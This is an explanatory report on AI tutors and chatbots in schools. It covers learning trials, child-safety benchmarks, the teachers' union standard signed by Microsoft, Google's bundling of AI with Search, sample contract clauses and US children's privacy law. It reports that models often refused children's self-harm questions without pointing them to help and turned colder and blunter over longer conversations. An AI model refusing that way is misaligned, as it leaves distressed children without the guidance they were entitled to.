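A supplier can instruct a model not to flatter children, but how reliably the model follows that instruction depends on how the developer trained it. Google can do everything in the middle column for Gemini, while a small tutoring company has to work with the model it rents.

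### The Turkish experiment

The rule about hints has the best evidence from real pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey that Fairplay cites in its call for a pause. The experiment took place in fall 2023 at one large school, in about fifty classrooms across grades nine to eleven. Its four 90-minute math sessions covered about 15% of the semester's material, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

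One group practiced with textbooks and notes, a second with GPT Base, which looked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor, which gave hints. Both AI versions ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their instructions.

During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. But on the exam, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group did worse than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group only matched it. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought that both tools were working, and that GPT Tutor was working especially well.

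Telling a chatbot to act as a tutor isn't enough. The researchers gave GPT Base that instruction too, and told it to follow the student's instructions carefully. They gave GPT Tutor the solution and common mistakes for each problem, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. A teacher who types "only give hints" into a general chatbot hasn't recreated GPT Tutor, and the researchers' preparation wouldn't cover a problem that a pupil brings from a different worksheet.

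The experiment also covered only one school, one subject and a few sessions, with a model that is now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes in math, which might improve their hints but also makes copying their answers more tempting.

### Later trials of AI tutors

A later trial in British classrooms had better results, with much more supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) covers 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools in May and June 2025. When pupils got a question wrong on Eedi, an online math platform, some received a written hint and others a live chat. Some chats were with a human tutor. In the rest, Google's LearnLM model drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote it before the pupil saw it.

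The best test of learning was the first question on the next topic. Pupils with LearnLM got it right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those with a written hint. LearnLM may have been no better than the human tutors, because the plausible range around its 5.5 percentage point advantage ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its advantage over written hints is much more certain.

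The trial's safety results are also encouraging. Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged, and when they later reviewed the ones they had edited, they found no harmful content and five factual errors. That is a good record for a math chat in which the model already had the full question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely mistake. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of a general chatbot that a pupil can ask about anything.

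The tutors' edits also point to a problem with the English rule about hints. The most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%, was pacing. LearnLM kept asking questions after pupils had understood the point or lost patience, and the tutors stepped in to let them move on. If an AI tutor followed the rule strictly with no human supervising it, pupils could switch to an ordinary chatbot, the kind of tool with which the Turkish students did worst. Another 19.5% of edits changed the tone, often to add a personal touch that LearnLM lacked, whereas following the English standards would tend to give a tutor less personality.

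Google has since built LearnLM's training into Gemini, so schools with Gemini get much of the model used in the trial. They don't get Eedi's prepared explanations or the human tutors who checked every message.

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that most research judges a tutor's replies one at a time or uses simulated students. It reports no known study of whether a tutor limited to hints changes its approach when a student stays stuck. A change of approach matters for a child who still doesn't understand after four hints. *EduGuard* (2026) tested programming tutors that relied on prompts to keep from giving answers away, and two of them still did so at a rate of roughly 15% or more. The supplier of an AI tutor can measure that rate before selling the product, and a school could reasonably ask for the figure.

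### Telling a model that it is talking to a child

A supplier can state the user's age by adding one line to a system prompt. Tests of child safety have found that this makes a large difference.

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, on subjects such as bullying, self-harm and online privacy. They tested 13 models on three versions of the questions. The first gave no sign that the user was a child. The second revealed it through the wording, such as by mentioning a friend at school. The third used neutral wording, but the system prompt said that the user was aged 7 to 11. Another AI model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safe content, suitable language and emotional support.

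Every model scored highest when the prompt gave the child's age, with an average gain of 1.67 points over the neutral version. The child's wording alone produced about half of that gain. When prompts gave no clue about age, the models mostly failed by giving answers too hard for a child to understand or by not telling the child where to get help. On self-harm, 83.8% of the answers refused without giving adequate guidance. Such answers would pass a filter that checks only for harmful content, but they could leave a frightened nine-year-old without a way to find help.

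A school would be well placed to prevent some failures if it were able to intervene. Of the 65 answers the study examined to questions in which a parent or relative might be the one hurting the child, about a quarter suggested going to a parent or family member without a caveat, and under a third named an adult outside the situation. A teacher who knew the family would not make that mistake, but teachers aren't part of these conversations.

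KORA, a nonprofit-style testing project that publishes its code and data, found much the same with a larger set of models. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that models failed in nearly half of the scenarios on average. Every model improved when the testers told it a specific age, by 26 points on average, but scores for psychological and emotional safety rose only 14 points, and scores for handling homework honestly rose 21 points and stayed low.

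The choice of model mattered about as much as the prompt. Anthropic's models had a median score of 75%, OpenAI's 55% and Mistral's 13%. If a supplier moved a tutor to a cheaper model, its score could fall by more than careful instructions had raised it, and the school would have no say in the decision. *MinorBench*, a smaller test, ran six models under different system prompts and also found that they varied widely in how well they refused unsuitable requests from children.

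Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash. These results date from spring 2026, and both companies have released newer models since. The results are still the best evidence for England's rule that suppliers should test a new version before pupils use it.

Both projects used AI models as judges, and Arif and colleagues didn't check their judge's scores directly against those of human experts. A score of 4.9 out of 5 is another model's rating of the answers and doesn't measure how children fared.

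### What happens over a longer conversation

A pupil in distress rarely says everything in one message. Arif and colleagues also had an AI model play a child who asked five questions in a row to reach a goal, such as getting the chatbot to explain an adult phrase overheard at school. The weaker models, including several from Meta's Llama family, got steadily worse as the conversation went on. Stronger models, including small ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, held up much better.

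Giving the child's age raised the quality of the whole conversation but did not measurably slow its decline. The decline consisted mostly of blunter refusals and less warmth, and the models did not generally start producing more harmful content. An AI tutor could therefore pass a content filter throughout and still become colder with each question, just as a child might be getting closer to saying what was wrong.

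The English standards expect filtering to last throughout a pupil's conversation, which could run to fifty messages over an evening of homework. The test, with only five questions, shows that even a short exchange can deteriorate, but suppliers can't use it to predict how their tutors will behave at message forty.

Longer conversations also reveal risks that no single message does. *CAREBench* (2026) tests models on earlier stages of harm, such as a question that would help an adult win a child's trust, or a child's growing attachment to the chatbot. It found consequential gaps in every leading model it tested. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) found that weaknesses varied with the simulated child's age, another reason to doubt that a single age band for everyone under 18 is enough.

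The same problem affects keyword filters. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found a model's safe behavior can depend on surface features of a request, such as words that look harmful. An administrator who adds blocked words to a filter gives it more of the kind of signal that models already overuse.

### Tests of finished products

A school buys a finished product with its own prompt and filters, so tests of bare models cover only part of what it needs to know. Some suppliers have started to run KORA on their own products. Herlin's *How Product Builders are Using KORA to Make Their Apps Safer* describes MyDD.ai, which had already invested heavily in safety and scored 88.3% overall, but only 61.9% on developmental risk, which includes giving children answers instead of guiding them. The company's chief executive called this "a blind spot". Another company,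 Pebble, changed its model provider because of its results, then rewrote its system prompt and ran the test again.

A school can ask whether a supplier has run such a test, and ask for the separate scores as well as the total, because MyDD.ai's weakest result didn't show in its total. The test doesn't cover filters that act after the model answers, or whether a warning reaches staff.

Default settings do little to protect children in consumer apps designed for everyone. In KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use*, testers used 11 apps on their default settings as a 10-year-old or a 15-year-old would, and 47% of 1,144 conversations failed. Seven of the apps coached a child on getting closer to an adult man. These results don't apply to Khanmigo or the school version of Gemini, which have different instructions and users.

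### Settings with evidence and settings without

Giving the model the child's age has the most support, since every model improved in both large tests. But the tests used a specific age or a narrow range. Google's "under 18" is much broader, and a model told only that the user is a minor may still explain things to a seven-year-old as if she were 16. The easiest improvement for Google and other suppliers may be to offer narrower age bands, which schools could fill in from their class lists.

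The next setting makes a chatbot give hints before answers. The Turkish experiment is good evidence that a well-prepared AI tutor avoids the harm a plain chatbot does, and weaker evidence that it teaches better than a textbook. The British trial suggests real gains, but a human checked every message. Neither study supports assuming that every chatbot with a hint mode is safe for learning.

The rules about time limits, persona and flattery rest mostly on judgment. The department cites no study showing that a hard time limit protects children, or what the limit should be. There is some evidence on persona, but it doesn't support the rule. Across KORA's 32 models, avoiding human-like behavior had almost no relationship with the overall safety score, while referring children to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult predicted it strongly. However, KORA scores single conversations, and the rule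 is meant to address the fear that a child will become attached over months. Sewell Setzer's case is a reason to take that fear seriously. It would be sensible for suppliers to follow these rules as precautions while researchers find out whether they work, since the rules do little to limit a math tutor.

The settings that schools control mostly concern access. Entering students' ages correctly is important because the supplier's safeguards depend on it. But a school can't decide how the AI tutor gives hints, which model it runs on or whether anyone tests the next version, and those choices had the largest effects in the tests.

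## Whether schools can make suppliers accept their conditions

When a supplier hasn't built the setting a school wants, the school can still ask for it in a contract. How much the supplier agrees to depends largely on what it would lose by refusing. In September 2026 Microsoft accepted conditions that a teachers' union had spent months negotiating. In November Google told American schools that they could either use its search engine with AI in it or not use it at all.

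### The agreement between the teachers' union and Microsoft

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, created the National Academy for AI Instruction in 2025 to train teachers to use AI. The academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is an agreement between the academy and any AI company that signs it. Microsoft signed first, on September 7. The AFT said there were no meaningful federal or state rules on AI in schools when it negotiated the agreement.

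The standard has ten principles, and a company has to accept all of them.

| Principle | What the company promises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No training on school data | Never trains models on what pupils and teachers type or upload | Safety and security work |
| 2. Data minimization | Collects only what the product needs; no biometric data or long-term profiles | A district can approve exceptions in writing |
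| 3. Customers own their data | No sale or advertising; the district sets how long data stays | Company has up to 180 days to delete data |
| 4. Human oversight | No companion features; switches by grade, age and use | Company must evaluate its protections on self-harm, with no pass mark |
| 5. Accountability | Outside security certificates; notice of data breaches within 72 hours | No fixed deadline for correcting a violation |
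| 6. Security | Encryption; yearly break-in tests by outsiders | Test results go to the academy, in confidence |
| 7. Transparency for families | Plain-language guides to its products | Districts and parents can't enforce the promise |
| 8. Equity and accessibility | Tools that work with screen readers; an independent study within a year | Districts can't enforce the promise of a study |
| 9. No feature creep or lock-in | Notice of major new features and a way to turn them off; free export of data | Notice can be a post on a website |
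| 10. Long-term data responsibility | Bans on training and sale that never expire | Two clauses disagree on how long the duty to report breaches lasts |

The training ban is the strongest of these promises. It covers prompts, answers, uploaded files and metadata, even after the company removes names, and it applies to data the company collected before signing. The company also can't use the data to generate artificial training examples.

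The main exception lets a company use pupils' data to detect and prevent harm such as self-harm, grooming, threats and security attacks. For example, the company may use real messages to improve a self-harm detector, but not a general model. This exception is sensible because a detector that has never seen how 12-year-olds write about self-harm will probably miss some cases. The company has to show that each use qualifies, and an officer must confirm every year, if the academy asks, that nothing learned from the data was used in other products. A district would find that hard to check itself. The standard also lets the company use technical data that it can't link to a person, such as crash reports, to improve its products, but not to train generative models.

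The companion ban covers features "designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency", and features that simulate friendship, encourage pupils to share sensitive information, or keep them engaged longer than the learning task requires. Because the ban depends largely on what the company designed a feature to do, a lonely pupil could become attached to an ordinary math tutor without the company breaking the ban. England's rules on names, avatars and phrases like "I think" are easier to check, because a tester can see whether a product follows them.

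The 72-hour notice applies only to data breaches, which the standard defines as unauthorized access to data, or its disclosure, alteration or destruction. The company has to tell the district within three days of becoming aware that someone has stolen pupils' chat logs, but it has no equivalent duty if it discovers that its tutor has been giving pupils dangerous dieting advice.

### Which products the standard covers

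The standard covers AI products that a company designs and markets mainly for students, teachers and school administrators. It excludes general-purpose products for search, communication, productivity and workplace assistance, even when schools license them. It is unclear whether the standard covers Copilot Chat, because Microsoft advertises it to schools but offers much the same assistant to offices. A district that adopts the standard should get Microsoft to list the covered products in writing.

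Microsoft also negotiated two changes in an addendum. The bans in the second principle don't apply to Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, its tools for practicing public speaking, which need to analyze a pupil's voice. Microsoft doesn't yet have a required certificate for managing AI systems and aims to get it by the end of 2027, when more than half of the agreement's two-year term will have passed.

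### How a district adopts and enforces it

A district has no rights under the agreement until it asks the company to add the protections to the district's contract. They can go into an existing privacy agreement, a license or an addendum. According to the fact sheet Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, any US district has been able to add them since November 1 without renegotiating its contract. The district takes on no new duties, so one that already uses Microsoft's school products has little reason not to ask.

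Once the protections are in its contract, the district can end the contract over a serious violation that Microsoft fails to correct, and can seek damages. The standard gives the district only the remedies "available under its agreement" or under the law, although the AFT presents these rights as a major gain for districts. If the district's existing contract limits damages to a year's fees, that limit probably still applies. Parents and pupils can't enforce the standard, though they may have other legal claims.

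The academy and the union have their own right to remove a company from the standard and announce the removal publicly. They must first give the company a "reasonable" time to correct the problem, and they can't remove it for being slow if it is working diligently on a remedy. They can go to court sooner to stop continuing serious harm. Microsoft also agrees to defend the academy and the union, and pay any damages, if a district or pupil sues them over one of its AI school products. It makes no such promise to the districts, which are much more likely to be sued.

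Microsoft can withdraw with 60 days' notice. A district whose contract already includes the protections would presumably keep them until that contract ended, since the contract is between the district and Microsoft. But a district that had waited could lose the chance to adopt them. This is a good reason to adopt the standard early, even for a district that doesn't plan to give pupils AI for another year.

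### What the union got and what it didn't

About two dozen of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States have shown interest in the standard. Anthropic has since signed it too, which would matter most for any products it sells directly to schools. If the invented district's tutor runs on an Anthropic model, the tutor is still the supplier's product, and the supplier hasn't signed anything.

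The standard requires less than Weingarten had asked for in a May speech, when she called for bans on AI tools that elementary pupils use themselves and on companion chatbots for anyone under 16. It has no minimum age, and for children under 13 it requires only that districts be able to apply stricter settings. It therefore does little for anyone who thinks a six-year-old shouldn't use a chatbot. New York and Los Angeles restricted pupils' use of AI through their moratoriums, which didn't require suppliers to sign anything.

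The academy isn't fully independent of the companies, either. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $23 million to start it, so it may have to discipline a company that funds it. Patricia Burch, an education professor at the University of Southern California, makes a criticism that applies to any such agreement. She told Rubin, in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI*, that companies make the important decisions "in product design", before a district chooses a contract.

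Still, the union got a large company to accept terms that no ordinary district could have won alone. As the country's second-largest teachers' union, it could offer Microsoft its approval in return, which was valuable at a time when parents were turning against AI in schools. Microsoft also competes for schools with Google, which had just angered many of them.

### Google's terms for Search

Google's dispute with schools began in August, when it extended Gemini in Google Classroom to pupils of all ages. Google (2026) announced the change in a notice dated August 4 and began the rollout on August 10. Administrators had at most six days to decide what to do, and many districts were on summer vacation.

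Google's Chris Phillips wrote that schools "should have control over AI in their classrooms" in the November blog post announcing that Gemini and Search would be off by default, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026). He then told *The New York Times* that pupils in schools that ban AI "will not have access to search" and will see a message from their school explaining that it isn't available.

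Rubin gives early 2027 as the start date. CNA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026) reports that Google told reporters in early November it would begin in the United States and then extend the change worldwide, but hadn't set a date. Schools therefore have to plan for losing Search partway through a school year without knowing exactly when.

Some education nonprofits told Rubin that Google had finally given schools the off switch they had asked for but had explained it badly. They are right about Gemini, which most critics wanted off by default. Google made that concession, switching Gemini from on to off by default, after a public outcry and moratoriums in the two largest districts. But schools can easily do without Gemini, and Google bundled AI with the product that pupils use every day.

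### Whether Google could separate them

Phillips justified the bundle by saying that search and AI are "deeply integrated". This is true in the sense that Google has used machine learning for years to interpret searches and rank results, and removing all of it would make the search engine much worse.

Schools mostly object to the answers Google's AI writes in its AI Overviews summaries and its chat-like AI Mode. Common Sense Media's *What to Know About Google Turning On Gemini for Schools* reports that, in its tests, these features completed all 180 homework assignments and also failed in all five categories of severe harm, which included missing signs of suicide risk. A school could reasonably want to remove those answers without caring how Google ranks the links below them.

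Several people and organizations outside Google have already found ways to hide its AI-written search answers. Jim Tyler, the technology director of a school district in Niles, Michigan, posted a free browser extension that removes the summaries and AI Mode but keeps the ordinary results. Fairfax County wrote its own plug-in months before Google's announcement. Securly, a company that sells web filters to schools, announced on November 4 that its filter blocks both features. If a district employee can hide the answers from outside, Google could very probably offer a switch that does the same. So although Google's explanation is good evidence that it can't remove all AI from search, it is weak evidence that it can't remove the AI-written answers.

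The workarounds are a poor substitute for a switch. According to Tyler's instructions, Google changes its search page often, which can stop the extension from working. Pupils could then see AI answers until someone in each district notices the problem and installs the repair.

Tammy Wincup, Securly's chief executive, told Rubin she was surprised by the size of the reaction, because her industry has been "having to hack all of these pieces" for schools for decades. Schools have coped this way, but it means that districts pay another company, or their own staff, to undo one supplier's design decision, and a district with one technician is the least able to do either.

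### The power to leave Google

Los Angeles had disabled AI Mode on pupils' devices at the start of the school year, and removed the summaries in November. Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told a school board committee that the district wasn't bound to Google's products if the changes conflicted with its priorities. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines by mid-November, according to Rubin.

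Changing the search engine is one of the easier ways for a school to put pressure on Google, because pupils can start using another one the same day. Leaving Google altogether would be much harder. The parents claim in their lawsuit that about 80% of US classrooms use Chromebooks, the low-cost laptops that run Google's software. A district that left would have to move its assignments, documents and accounts, retrain its teachers, and possibly replace its laptops.

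Schools don't pay Google for each search, so Google loses no revenue directly when a district switches to a rival. But it probably doesn't want several hundred thousand children to grow up using that rival, and other districts may follow the large ones. A district of 20,000 pupils could also switch, but Google might not notice the loss of so few users.

### Appeals to Congress, regulators and the courts

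Schools that can't bargain with a supplier can ask the government to intervene. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using its "monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts urged Google's chief executive to reverse the policy and asked for an answer by November 30.

Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, all House Democrats, then asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. According to the Associated Press, they argue in their letter that Google is using its dominance in search to "leap-frog" companies that sell AI tutors by putting its Guided Learning feature into Classroom. Guided Learning helps pupils step by step, which is closer to what worked in the Turkish experiment than an ordinary chatbot is. The lawmakers say schools should be able to choose between Google's version and a rival's,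 and they object that Google is still refining its version while pupils use it.

The argument resembles what American antitrust lawyers call tying, in which a company with power over one product makes customers take another to get it. Google's power in search would be fairly easy to argue, because a federal judge ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market. It would be harder to show that AI-written answers are a separate product and not just a newer way of showing search results. Google's claim that the answers are deeply integrated would help it on that point too.

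Parents filed a class action against Google on December 1 in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are seeking an order removing Gemini from Google's education products, but no money. Google replied that it would review the claims and that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms, including the ability to "set digital curfews". It didn't mention a switch for AI in Search.

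A win for the parents would take the choice away from both Google and the schools that want Gemini. An order requiring Google to offer Search without AI answers would fit the districts' complaint better. Neither an investigation nor a class action is likely to finish before early 2027, so unless a judge steps in early or Google changes its terms, districts will have to decide under the current ones.

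### Shared agreements and rubrics

Districts usually rely on standard documents that let them share the work of bargaining with suppliers. Most school purchases do not involve a national union or a dispute with Google.

The most widely used kind is a shared student-data agreement. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of state alliances of school districts, publishes a standard contract that covers what a supplier may do with pupils' data. A supplier that signs it with one district can also sign a general offer, which lets other districts in the state accept the same terms by adding their signatures. A small district can therefore get a large district's terms without hiring a lawyer to negotiate. Microsoft's agreement with the union works in much the same way.

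These agreements deal with data, so a supplier can comply fully while its AI tutor does pupils' homework for them or ignores a child who says he wants to die. Their terms also tend to settle at whatever most suppliers will accept, because the agreements are meant to gather many signatures.

Vetting rubrics are lists of questions for scoring every product the same way, and schools can expand them. A district that uses the shared K-12CVAT questionnaire could add questions about how an AI tutor responds to a distressed child and how often it gives away solutions. The district should set a minimum score for each subject, because a product can get a good total despite a weak result in one subject, as MyDD.ai did on KORA's child safety test.

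A district can use a rubric to decide which products to refuse, but refusing a product will lead the supplier to change it only if the lost business costs the supplier enough. The supplier accountability programs that the Federation of American Scientists wants states to set up could raise that cost. A state that negotiated for all its districts, or barred them from buying from a supplier that broke its promises, would have far more power over suppliers than a single district. The state would also have to hire people who understand AI products.

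### The 20,000-pupil district's bargaining power

Suppose the invented district pays $10 a year for each pupil to use the tutor, or $200,000 in total. If the supplier earns $5 million a year, the district provides 4% of its income. The supplier might agree to some unusual terms to keep that income, especially if other districts wanted the same ones. Ten such districts acting together would provide 40% of its income and could probably get most of what they asked for.

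A school district has almost no power over the company that trained the model behind its AI tutor, because that company wouldn't notice if the tutor disappeared. The district has more power over the tutor's supplier, but the supplier can do little to change the model. The district's contract therefore has to rely on what the supplier can do itself, such as choosing a different model, adding filters, or telling the district what it knows.

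The five clauses below are written with that in mind. A lawyer would have to fit them to the district's state law.

### Five clauses for the district's contract

The first clause deals with changes to the model.

> The Supplier will give the District 30 days' written notice before it changes the model, system prompt or filters behind the tutor, and will include its child-safety test results for the old and new versions. The District may pause the tutor until it accepts the change and will owe no fees for that period. The Supplier may correct an urgent safety fault immediately if it tells the District within two school days.

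At present the district might never learn that the model had changed. This clause would give it a month to look at the results and repeat its own trial. Anthropic gives its customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so a supplier would have about 30 days to choose and test a replacement before it had to tell the district. The clause doesn't let the district keep the old model, because the supplier can't promise that. The union's standard is weaker here, because its closing checklist mentions "required 30-day notices" but none of its ten principles sets a 30-day notice period for changes.

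The second clause is meant to prevent a bundle like Google's.

> Each generative AI feature will have its own switch, which the District can set separately for each grade. New features will stay off until the District turns them on. Turning off an AI feature will not remove any other feature or raise the price.

Suppose the supplier adds a voice chat to the tutor in January. The clause would let the district leave it off for everyone or allow it only in high school French classes, rather than risk having it appear for pupils without warning. If the district adopted a moratorium, the clause would also let it turn off the AI and keep the supplier's ordinary practice exercises. Several suppliers had to separate their AI from their exercises quickly when New York announced its ban. Google would almost certainly refuse to sign this for Search, but a small supplier that already builds switches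 for different age groups could agree to it fairly cheaply.

The third clause extends the 72-hour rule from stolen data to harm.

> The tutor will not open to pupils until the District has confirmed two staff contacts for urgent alerts. The Supplier will send both contacts any alert about suicide, self-harm or abuse within 15 minutes of the flagged message. The Supplier will tell the District within 72 hours of learning that the tutor gave a pupil a seriously harmful answer or that an alert failed.

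The clause's first sentence prevents the empty contact list that Khan Academy warns about. Its last sentence would give the district information that only the supplier has, including faults found through pupils in other districts. The supplier would have to leave out anything that identified those pupils. Suppliers may resist this last sentence because a written admission could help a family that sues, but they might accept a narrower version that defines "seriously harmful" with examples. The clause doesn't ensure that anyone reads an alert at 10 p.m., so the district would have to arrange that itself.

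The fourth clause deals with companies that the district has no contract with.

> The Supplier will not use pupils' messages, with or without names, to train any model, except to improve software that detects danger to pupils. It will give the District a list of every company that receives those messages and will bind each one to this clause by contract. It will give 30 days' notice before adding a company, and the District may then end this contract without penalty.

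Under this clause, the district would hear about a new company directly and could leave the contract, instead of watching for changes to a web page like Khan Academy's. OpenAI and Anthropic already promise not to train on business customers' data by default, so the supplier could probably pass on the training ban easily. Stricter terms, such as immediate deletion, may be harder to pass on because a developer can decline to change its standard agreement for a small customer. The district should therefore ask to see the developer's terms before it relies on the supplier's promise.

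The fifth clause sets out what happens when the others fail.

> The District may suspend the tutor immediately if it reasonably believes that pupils are at risk. If the Supplier does not correct a serious violation within 30 days, the District may end this contract, recover the fees for the unused period and export its records free of charge. No limit on the Supplier's liability applies to injury to a pupil, and the Supplier will carry at least $5 million of insurance for such claims.

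The district can always tell pupils to stop using the tutor, but without this clause it might go on paying for software it had turned off. The 30-day limit is also firmer than the "reasonable" period in the union's standard.

The sentence on liability matters most to an injured child's family. If the contract limited the supplier's liability to a year's fees, the district could recover at most $200,000 from the supplier, however large the family's claim against the district. The limit wouldn't normally bind a family that sued the supplier directly, but the supplier might have little money to pay them, so the clause also requires insurance.

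A small supplier is most likely to refuse the insurance clause. Some insurers have started to exclude claims about generative AI from their standard policies, so the supplier may not be able to find affordable cover. If the district has to give something up, it could accept a lower insurance figure in return for the first and third clauses, which cost the supplier less and are more likely to prevent an injury. If a supplier refuses even to say when it changes the model, the district has a good reason to buy a different tutor.

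## Who can consent for a child and who answers for the data

Suppose an 11-year-old in the invented district pastes an essay about her summer into the AI tutor and asks for help with the spelling. The essay says her family stayed home because her father lost his job for stealing from the shop where he worked, and that she promised not to tell anyone. The supplier now has the essay, and so, at least briefly, does the developer whose model processes it. The district's contract can limit what both companies do with it, but her parents never saw the contract, and the district's right to agree to it on her behalf is less settled than many schools assume.

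### Parental consent under COPPA

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) protects children under 13. It applies to companies that aim online services at those children or know they are collecting a child's personal information. The law calls such a company an "operator", and the supplier of a school's AI tutor is usually one.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rules. The latest version (FTC, 2025) requires a company to notify parents and get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or discloses a child's information. The company must make a reasonable effort to check that the person consenting is the parent. Parents can also review the information collected, have it deleted and stop further collection.

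The FTC counts names and email addresses as personal information, along with facts about a child or her parents that a company collects from the child and combines with an identifier, such as her login. What the girl wrote about her father's theft therefore becomes personal information once the tutor saves her essay under her account.

COPPA does not protect the invented district's pupils who are 13 or older, about 8,000 in all. It mostly exempts nonprofits, so it may not bind Khan Academy. It also puts no duties on public schools, although companies often rely on a school's signature to comply with it.

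### School authorization

If the tutor's supplier had to get verified consent from 12,000 families, a teacher couldn't use the tutor with a whole class until every parent had replied. The FTC has allowed a way around this since 1999, when it issued the first COPPA rule and commented that a company could presume that a school authorizing data collection had obtained the parents' consent. Later FTC guidance lets a school consent in the parents' place, which is known as school authorization.

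A school can authorize a company to collect a child's data only for educational purposes. The company may use the data for the school's benefit but not for any other commercial purpose. It must give the school the notices it would otherwise send to parents, and let the school review and delete the data. The FTC recommends that the school or district make the decision, rather than an individual teacher.

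The supplier could therefore use the girl's essay to correct her spelling, but not to advertise summer camps to her family. The FTC said in 2025 that giving children's information to another company to train AI isn't integral to a service, so it requires separate parental consent. A school's authorization almost certainly wouldn't cover training a developer's general model. It is less clear whether the supplier could use the essay to make the tutor better at teaching spelling.

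In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding school authorization to its children's privacy rule as an exception to parental consent. A company would have needed a written agreement with the school. It could have used pupils' data to run and improve the service the school had authorized, but not for advertising.

The FTC left these provisions out of the final rule. It explains in *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* that the Department of Education had announced plans in fall 2024 to amend its student privacy regulations, including those on sharing records with outside companies. The FTC didn't want to adopt requirements that might conflict with the amended regulations, so it said it would keep enforcing its existing guidance. The commissioners approved the final rule 5–0, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of it. The FTC did add a ban on keeping children's information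 indefinitely, which also applies to companies in schools.

The FTC is still waiting for the Department of Education. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) lists September 2026 as the planned date for a proposal on disclosures to outside vendors, but the department doesn't appear to have published one by early December. So school authorization still depends on the 1999 comment and the guidance that followed, which the FTC can change more easily than a rule.

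### The Edmodo order

The FTC's 2023 case against Edmodo shows how a supplier can misuse a school's authorization. Edmodo ran a platform where teachers posted assignments and messages for their classes. According to the government's complaint, it used pupils' personal information to sell advertising and kept it longer than necessary. Edmodo said in its terms that schools and teachers were "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA, but didn't properly explain what it collected or how they should get parents' consent. No school could have authorized the advertising, because it isn't an educational purpose.

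Edmodo settled under an order that barred it from requiring more information from children than an activity needed, and from using schools as go-betweens to get parents' consent. It also had to delete any models or algorithms built with data it had collected from children without proper consent or authorization. The penalty was $6 million, but the FTC suspended it because Edmodo couldn't pay. The company had already closed its American service in September 2022.

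Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the FTC's arguments, and the order binds only Edmodo. The case is still a clear warning to suppliers that they can't pass their COPPA duties to a school through their terms of service. A supplier of AI tutors that put the same sentence in its contract would risk a similar complaint.

### Whether a school's signature binds parents

IXL Learning, which sells practice software to schools, tried to extend a school's consent beyond data collection to arbitration. Three mothers sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had collected and profited from their children's data without consent. According to *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2024), the children attended two Kansas public school districts that used IXL in lessons, and the mothers wanted to represent millions of other pupils. IXL asked the court to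 send the dispute to private arbitration. The districts had accepted terms with an arbitration clause, and IXL argued that they had done so on the parents' behalf.

In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc.*, decided on April 13, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges found IXL's main evidence inadequate. That evidence was one sentence in its terms, in which a school promises that it has authority to consent for parents to the collection of information from children under 13. Under California law, a person can't become someone's agent just by claiming to be one, and the parents had never given the schools this authority. The schools had also claimed authority only to consent to data collection, which is much less significant than giving up the right to go to court.

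IXL also cited the FTC's 1999 comment to argue that COPPA itself made schools the parents' agents. The judges found no support for this in the law or the rule. The FTC (2024) had filed a brief against IXL's interpretation, arguing that COPPA doesn't deal with arbitration.

The judges were ruling on arbitration, so schools can still authorize data collection. But they described the rule's list of exceptions to parental consent as exhaustive, and school authorization isn't on that list. A parent could cite that passage to argue that a supplier needed her consent, regardless of what the school had signed. The FTC's abandoned proposal would have added an exception for school authorization.

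IXL won on a different point. The mothers knew about the terms by the time they sued, and they wrote in their complaint that their children were still using the software. In California, someone who voluntarily accepts the benefit of a deal can become bound by its obligations. The trial judge had thought the children's use wasn't voluntary, because Kansas requires children to attend school. The appeals judges said that Kansas doesn't require children to use IXL, and that the mothers had to prove they couldn't avoid it. They sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether each family had accepted the terms by continuing to use IXL. In June, that ruling was still the latest entry in Law360's case tracker for *Shanahan et al v. IXL Learning, Inc*.

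The ruling isn't binding precedent, but it suggests that a mother who reads the tutor's terms, worries about them and still lets her daughter keep doing her homework may have accepted them, while a mother who never looks at them is hard to bind. The law firm Miller Nash expects the decision to make class actions of this kind harder to sustain (*Ninth Circuit makes arbitration easier*). A worried parent would do well to ask the school in writing for an alternative to the software, because a refusal would be good evidence that the child had no choice.

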